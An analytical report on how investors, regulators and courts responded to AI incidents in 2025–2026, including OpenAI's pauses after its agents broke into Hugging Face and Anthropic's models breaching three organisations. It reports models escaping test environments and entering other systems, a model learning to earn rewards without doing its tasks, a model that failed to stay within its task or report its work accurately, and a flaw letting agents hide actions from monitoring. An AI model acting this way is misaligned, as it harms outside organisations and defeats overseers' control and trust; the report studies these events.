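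In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) found a similar gain after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a powerful free model in January 2025. American companies with high exposure to generative AI returned 1.2% more than those with low exposure, presumably because investors expected AI to become cheaper for the high-exposure companies.

When an AI developer releases a product, shares in companies it competes with can fall. Shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell information and software to lawyers, fell after an Anthropic announcement, according to *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) by the consultancy Brattle. Brattle warns that such spillovers can distort event studies, which estimate how much an event changed a company's share price. If an incident lowers a developer's shares by 5% and those of other AI companies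 by 3%, a researcher who compares the developer with an index of AI companies would attribute a loss of only about 2% to the incident.

Keil, Martin and Schiereck, in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, studied 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. The companies' shares returned an average of −0.176% over three days, a small but statistically significant loss.

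None of these studies measures how a release affects the developer's own share price, so their results cannot be compared with the losses that Song and colleagues found after failures. The claim that investors reward releases more reliably than they punish harm remains unproven. A developer's clearest reward for a release is revenue, and the fall in SoftBank's shares in December suggests that investors watch revenue closely.

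### OpenAI's growth after the Hugging Face break-in

A private developer has no daily share price, so outsiders have to judge its losses from funding rounds, reported revenue and contracts. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The valuation and revenue figures from before and after the break-in come from the press and the company.

| Date | Annual run rate | Valuation |
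|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Above $20 billion | |
| March 2026 | | $852 billion |
| Mid-August 2026 | Above $40 billion | |
| Late September 2026 | | $1.4 trillion sought |
| Later in autumn 2026 | | $1.25 trillion sought |
| End of November 2026 | $50 billion | |

OpenAI's finance chief gave the first run rate, Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Reuters reported the March valuation in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

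Even the lower of the two valuations OpenAI sought in the autumn is 47% above the March figure, but the break-in may still have reduced what the company could ask for. If it could otherwise have asked for $1.3 trillion, the loss was $50 billion. The autumn valuations are also asking prices, not prices that investors have paid.

Revenue growth can also hide a loss. Between the end of 2025 and mid-August, OpenAI's run rate grew by almost 10% a month. At that pace, a company that suddenly lost 5% of its revenue would make it up in about two and a half weeks. Someone comparing June with September would see 25% growth, and couldn't tell that it would otherwise have been 32%.

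Long contracts further delay evidence of customers leaving. Suppose a fifth of a developer's business clients decide in mid-July to leave, but each has a yearly contract, and the renewal dates are spread evenly over the year. By the end of November, the developer would have lost only 7.5% of its business revenue.

Growth slowed after August, to less than 7% a month. If the earlier pace had continued, the run rate would have reached about $55 billion by the end of November, $5 billion more than the actual figure. Some of that gap could be business lost because of the break-in, but the weak debut of GPT-6.2 probably contributed too. OpenAI also paused some training after the break-in, which may have reduced its sales by delaying better models, even if no customer left in protest.

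The revenue figures are doubtful. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, gave a figure in late September that is $20 billion higher than the one reported for the end of November. If both were right and measured the same thing, OpenAI would have lost more than a quarter of its revenue in two months. It is much more likely that one is wrong or that they define revenue differently, and a discrepancy that large could hide almost any reaction by customers.

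The share prices of OpenAI's backers are a poor measure of how investors respond to incidents at OpenAI. If OpenAI made up a third of SoftBank's value, a 3% fall in OpenAI's value would lower SoftBank's share price by only 1%, which is well within an ordinary day's movement.

### Anthropic's revenue and listing

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). When the company went public, it reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the nine months to 30 September, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

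These numbers allow a rough check on whether customers left. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and reportedly $65 billion at the end of July. If the run rate grew by the same percentage each month, the company took in about $16.5 billion by the end of July, leaving $16.7 billion for August and September, or about $100 billion a year. If it grew by the same dollar amount each month, the company took in about $11.6 billion in the last two months, or $70 billion a year. Both rates are above July's, so revenue seems to have kept rising after the disclosure. It might have risen faster without the breaches, and the $65 billion figure comes from a single unnamed source.

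Investors then gave Anthropic a record amount of money. The company priced its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78 and expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the sale. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, even though American stock indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By then investors knew about the breaches and the European and American inquiries. Anthropic also faced a lawsuit from advocacy groups that accused it and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. These problems may have cost Anthropic money, but they did not stop it from raising capital.

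The first-day gain shows only that the company and its banks sold the shares for less than other buyers would pay. It does not show that investors had forgiven the breaches. Nobody can measure a fall, because the shares had no market price before the breaches became known. Some buyers may not have wanted to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company, as one analyst told The Korea Times. The concerns the newspaper reported were the cost of computing and the doubtful returns on it.

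The listing also suggests that investors did not expect caution to ruin Anthropic. Amodei, its chief executive, had called in September for the industry to slow down. On the day of the listing he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in the safety of Anthropic's systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors were still willing to pay $83 a share, though they may have assumed that rivals would slow down too, or that Anthropic would not wait long when a delay became expensive.

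A future incident will give clearer evidence of how investors respond, but only if the loss is large. If Anthropic's shares normally move by about 4% a day, a three-day loss would have to exceed 13.6% to be statistically significant. That is more than $200 billion at the company's value in early December.

### Does harm to outsiders cost less?

The earlier evidence from pollution and British finance suggests that a developer whose model harms strangers will lose little beyond the expected legal penalties. The AI evidence does not contradict this prediction, but no published study has tested it directly by sorting AI incidents by whether the victims dealt with the company.

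Grok comes closest to a clear example. In early January 2026, while people were using the chatbot to make sexualised images of women and children, its developer xAI announced $20 billion of new investment, more than the $15 billion it had sought. A month later, SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. The images could harm people who had no dealings with xAI, and its investors did not visibly withdraw. However, the investors had probably agreed to the funding before the scandal grew, and Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so neither the funding nor the valuation is good evidence of how investors reacted to the scandal.

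The Hugging Face break-in is a limited test of how investors and customers respond to harm to outsiders. The victim was an outsider, but the break-in could also have alarmed OpenAI's own customers, and OpenAI's figures are too rough to show whether it did.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest linking their incidents to share prices, fines and lawsuits, which could provide a proper test. A researcher could then compare how share prices reacted to incidents that harmed customers and incidents that harmed strangers. If the companies' shares normally move by 1.5% a day, about 106 incidents of each type would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. There are probably enough incidents, but 76% of them involve five companies: Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft. For a company worth $3 trillion, one percentage point is $30 billion, far more than most AI incidents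 could plausibly cost. Smaller listed companies would give a better test, although the result might not apply to the largest ones.

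## What led AI developers to delay or withdraw releases

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, and OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to release. The threat of financial loss could explain these decisions, since both companies were facing investigations and preparing to sell shares. Their models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, which was a reason to stop regardless of the risk of lawsuits.

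### Attributing a decision to a cause

A financial threat caused a decision if the developer would have decided differently without it. Outsiders can rarely prove this, but five checks help.

1. Fix the dates. A penalty cannot have caused a decision that the company made before it could foresee the penalty. Companies often decide weeks before they announce.
2. List the penalties in force or threatened at that time, including lost contracts and a failed share offering, and compare them with the cost of the delay.
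3. Compare the stated reasons with internal evidence, such as emails, test results and testimony. Companies like to describe a pause as voluntary, and the governments suing them like to describe it as forced.
4. Look at what the change covers. A company that fears a particular law may restrict a product only where that law applies, but a technical danger exists everywhere.
5. See what resumed, and when. A company that resumes after a repair, with lawsuits still pending, was probably waiting for the repair.

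Evidence helps distinguish between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose an observer thinks fear of lawsuits and the need for a repair are equally likely causes of a company's pause. Either would probably lead to a pause straight after a break-in, so the pause leaves the odds unchanged. If the company then resumes while lawsuits are pending, and the observer thinks this is 60% likely for a company that needed a repair and 20% likely for one that feared lawsuits, the odds become three to one in favour of the repair. Both motives may be present, and either might have been enough alone.

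### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did most of this. Hugging Face, one of those organisations, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

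| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Legal pressure around that time |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Pauses some training for two weeks | Hugging Face's report to law enforcement |
| 7 August | Slows work on Astra | New EU powers over AI models since 2 August |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest training run | California's investigation, public by 6 September |
| 20 September | Halts training of its most capable models | Californian and federal investigations |
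| 28 September | Withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | The same investigations |
| 1 October | Resumes training | Federal investigation confirmed the day before |
| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | California's lawsuit, filed the day before |

#### The August pause

OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the break-in, it had stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by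 about 20%.

OpenAI's pause covered the kind of work from which the models had escaped. Smaller training runs and work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This fits a technical need to contain the models, but a company worried only about lawsuits would also have acted to prevent another escape, because it could have harmed another victim.

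OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. Legal pressure had not eased by then. When California's investigation became public in early September, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico. The timing therefore somewhat supports the view that OpenAI paused the run for containment rather than because of legal pressure, although well-documented safeguards would also help it answer a claim of negligence.

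OpenAI's safety rules do not explain why it paused when it did. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had been exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments for weeks before the break-in, and that the company missed or failed to act on the warning signs. Perhaps the staff who saw the signs did not understand them, or perhaps managers paused only because the break-in harmed an outsider and brought publicity and legal risk. Internal messages could show which explanation is right, and California's lawsuit may make some of them public.

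#### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI slowed development of Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, because early tests suggested it might have "Critical" cyber abilities, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework, first published in 2023, required OpenAI to wait for adequate safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

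On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing the model but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself. They compare two different models, so they don't show how much the delay improved Astra.

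A rough calculation rules out California's fine of at most $1 million per violation as a financial reason for OpenAI to delay Astra. OpenAI had announced no release date, so the length of the delay is unknown. If it was four weeks, and Astra would have added 10% to revenue then running at $40 billion a year, the delay cost about $300 million in revenue. Avoiding a claim for damages after a major cyberattack could have been worth that much.

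OpenAI's own rules are the best-supported explanation for Astra's delay, because the company had written down in advance what a Critical rating would require. However, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that those rules leave OpenAI some discretion. There is little evidence that the government ordered the delay, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration". OpenAI may still have wanted to avoid an order.

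#### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the halt, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Technical need explains this halt better than it explains any of OpenAI's other decisions in 2026. OpenAI was evidently not waiting for legal pressure to ease, since a Federal Trade Commission official had confirmed an investigation of the company the day before training resumed.

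OpenAI confirmed during the halt that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. It had problems staying within its authorised task and telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) noted that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The company therefore gave up a good occasion for a launch, but GPT-6 Astra remained available, so OpenAI lost only what the newer version would have added.

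A model that exceeds its instructions is dangerous, and it is also a poor product that exposes its developer to lawsuits. A business whose files it deletes may sue or buy from another developer. The record therefore cannot show whether a delay or withdrawal resulted from safety rules or from fear of liability or lost contracts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the decision, argues that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. Because the paper came out the same day, it is weak evidence of what caused the decision.

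Fear of harming its stock-market listing is a less convincing explanation, because OpenAI had already postponed the listing to 2027. But the company was still seeking private investment, and another incident might have made that harder to raise.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, the day after California sued and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. It had presumably planned the launch before the lawsuit, but went ahead anyway. An outsider would need GPT-6.1's and GPT-6.2's results on the same tests to tell whether better safeguards or competition determined the release date.

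#### Developments since October

On 22 October the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier that year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

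In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI said a model now needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage of development or release, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases. The changes have therefore lasted beyond the summer's pauses, but the legal pressure has also continued.

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about its safeguards. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. California is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each incident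 as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, or about two minutes of revenue. Courts can count violations differently, though. In a case over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, California courts counted about 240,000 and made Johnson & Johnson pay $302 million.

California is also asking a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These demands could cost OpenAI far more than the fine. OpenAI could have foreseen such a lawsuit in July, but it made its main decisions months before it knew what California would demand.

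Government pressure is easier to trace in OpenAI's November agreements to admit four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act. But the statement ITPro quotes is milder, saying that the assessments "also support" commitments OpenAI made under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September.

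### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems because an outside evaluator had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. After disclosing this on 30 July, the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By 31 August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training. It added real-time monitoring to both and isolated the evaluations more strictly. Some training environments remained closed until staff could review them.

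Anthropic's pauses, like OpenAI's, covered the activities that had gone wrong and ended after repairs, which is consistent with a technical reason for pausing. The disclosure is harder to explain by fear of lawsuits, because two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic contacted them, and silence might have kept it hidden. But OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic's search, and a company about to sell shares can face expensive claims if investors later discover that it concealed something important.

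The strongest evidence for technical motives comes from before the incidents. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. No public scandal had forced Anthropic to take these steps, but it described them only after the summer's incidents, when it had reason to emphasise its earlier care. Some of the work also protected customers' data and the models themselves, which have commercial value.

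Anthropic's release rules could not have prevented the incidents, because they depended on tests that missed the problem. Anthropic said in a later assessment that its pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Anthropic's statement in mid-August that it need not pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had also paused some training for several weeks. Because both companies were preparing share offerings and their responses were more alike than they had first appeared, the comparison provides little evidence about whether a planned listing dictates how a developer responds to an incident.

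Anthropic separately delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. It said the delay had nothing to do with any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Staff may have partly influenced the company's caution. Many employees signed a letter calling for AI companies to coordinate their pace, but some senior leaders signed it too, so it is not clear evidence that staff forced managers to act.

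### Competition and Anthropic's changed pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise it had made in 2023 to pause training if it could not make its models adequately safe. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

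Competition is the best-supported explanation for this change, partly because it reflects badly on a company that markets itself on safety. The law may also have contributed, since California had begun penalising developers in January for breaking their own safety frameworks. Those fines are too small to explain much, but lawsuits for misleading the public can cost more.

Pressure from the Pentagon probably wasn't why Anthropic dropped its pledge, though some observers suspected it was. On the day the new policy took effect, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to end a contract worth up to $200 million unless Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up the contract rather than agree, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

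Anthropic's summer pauses show that a developer can stop some work without a binding pledge. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI paused over the same summer, so Anthropic took less competitive risk than if it had stopped alone for a year.

OpenAI also treats competition as the main obstacle to caution. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It cited the competitive disadvantage from its September halt as a reason for common standards. OpenAI has an interest in exaggerating that disadvantage, because common standards would restrain its rivals. Its argument is still consistent with Gan's model, in which a rule for all labs reduces danger much more than restraint by one lab.

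Such a rule works only if developers can check one another. OpenAI suggested defining the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that labs' scores are hard to compare, and InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures.

### When lawsuits or regulators came first

#### Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, is not a frontier developer, but it made one of the clearest withdrawals. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. Character.AI announced new safety measures the same day. Two more families sued that December, and within days the company introduced a separate model for teenagers.

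A judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case in May 2025, and in September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies. On 29 October, Character.AI said it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats by 25 November. In the announcement, it mentioned questions from regulators and news reports about teenagers.

The sequence of events and Character.AI's own statements both suggest that legal and regulatory pressure was a cause of the ban, but they don't show whether lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity mattered most. Earlier, cheaper changes had not ended the lawsuits, which may explain why the company went further. The ban was also fairly affordable, since fewer than 10% of the company's users said they were minors. Character.AI settled with several families in January 2026, but Kentucky sued it the same month, so the settlements don't show what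 the company would do without legal pressure.

#### Teenagers using ChatGPT

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before killing himself, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. That day the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and said it was working on parental controls. It then announced plans to estimate users' ages and give minors a more restricted version of ChatGPT, and released the parental controls on 29 September.

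OpenAI also faced pressure from state officials. Kelley Drye's *Too much chatter* (2025) described state attorneys general criticising AI chatbots and California's legislature considering a bill on companion chatbots for children. The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about its safety in September, and they could obstruct the corporate restructuring it wanted, which gave them far more leverage than most fines would. OpenAI had probably begun some of the work before the lawsuit, since parental controls take time to build, but the timing suggests that outside pressure at least hastened it.

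ChatGPT stayed on the market after the changes, and OpenAI still faced legal risk. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November at least eight states had sued over harm to users, including children. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists further protections for teenagers dated 30 October 2026. Continuing pressure may therefore be leading to further changes, but nobody has yet measured whether they make teenagers safer.

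#### Grok's image tool

From late December 2025, people used Grok on the social network X to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images through posts. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, opened an investigation into X. Two days later X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing.

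The European Commission opened its formal investigation on 26 January, after both restrictions, so it cannot have caused them. However, the Commission had already ordered X to preserve documents and had fined it in December over other matters.

Fear of regulators explains the restrictions better than any technical need does. The model had not become harder to control, and X could have limited the tool before anyone complained. X also said it would block some requests to generate such images only in countries where they were illegal, which suggests that the law determined how much it restricted. Public anger and pressure on Apple and Google to remove the apps came at the same time, so their effects can't be separated from the effect of regulators.

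The restrictions also applied mainly where the images were most visible. In a mid-January test, Reuters journalists asked the separate Grok chatbot to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often warning that the person had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. In another test at the end of the month, after the EU investigation had begun, it did so for 29 of 43.
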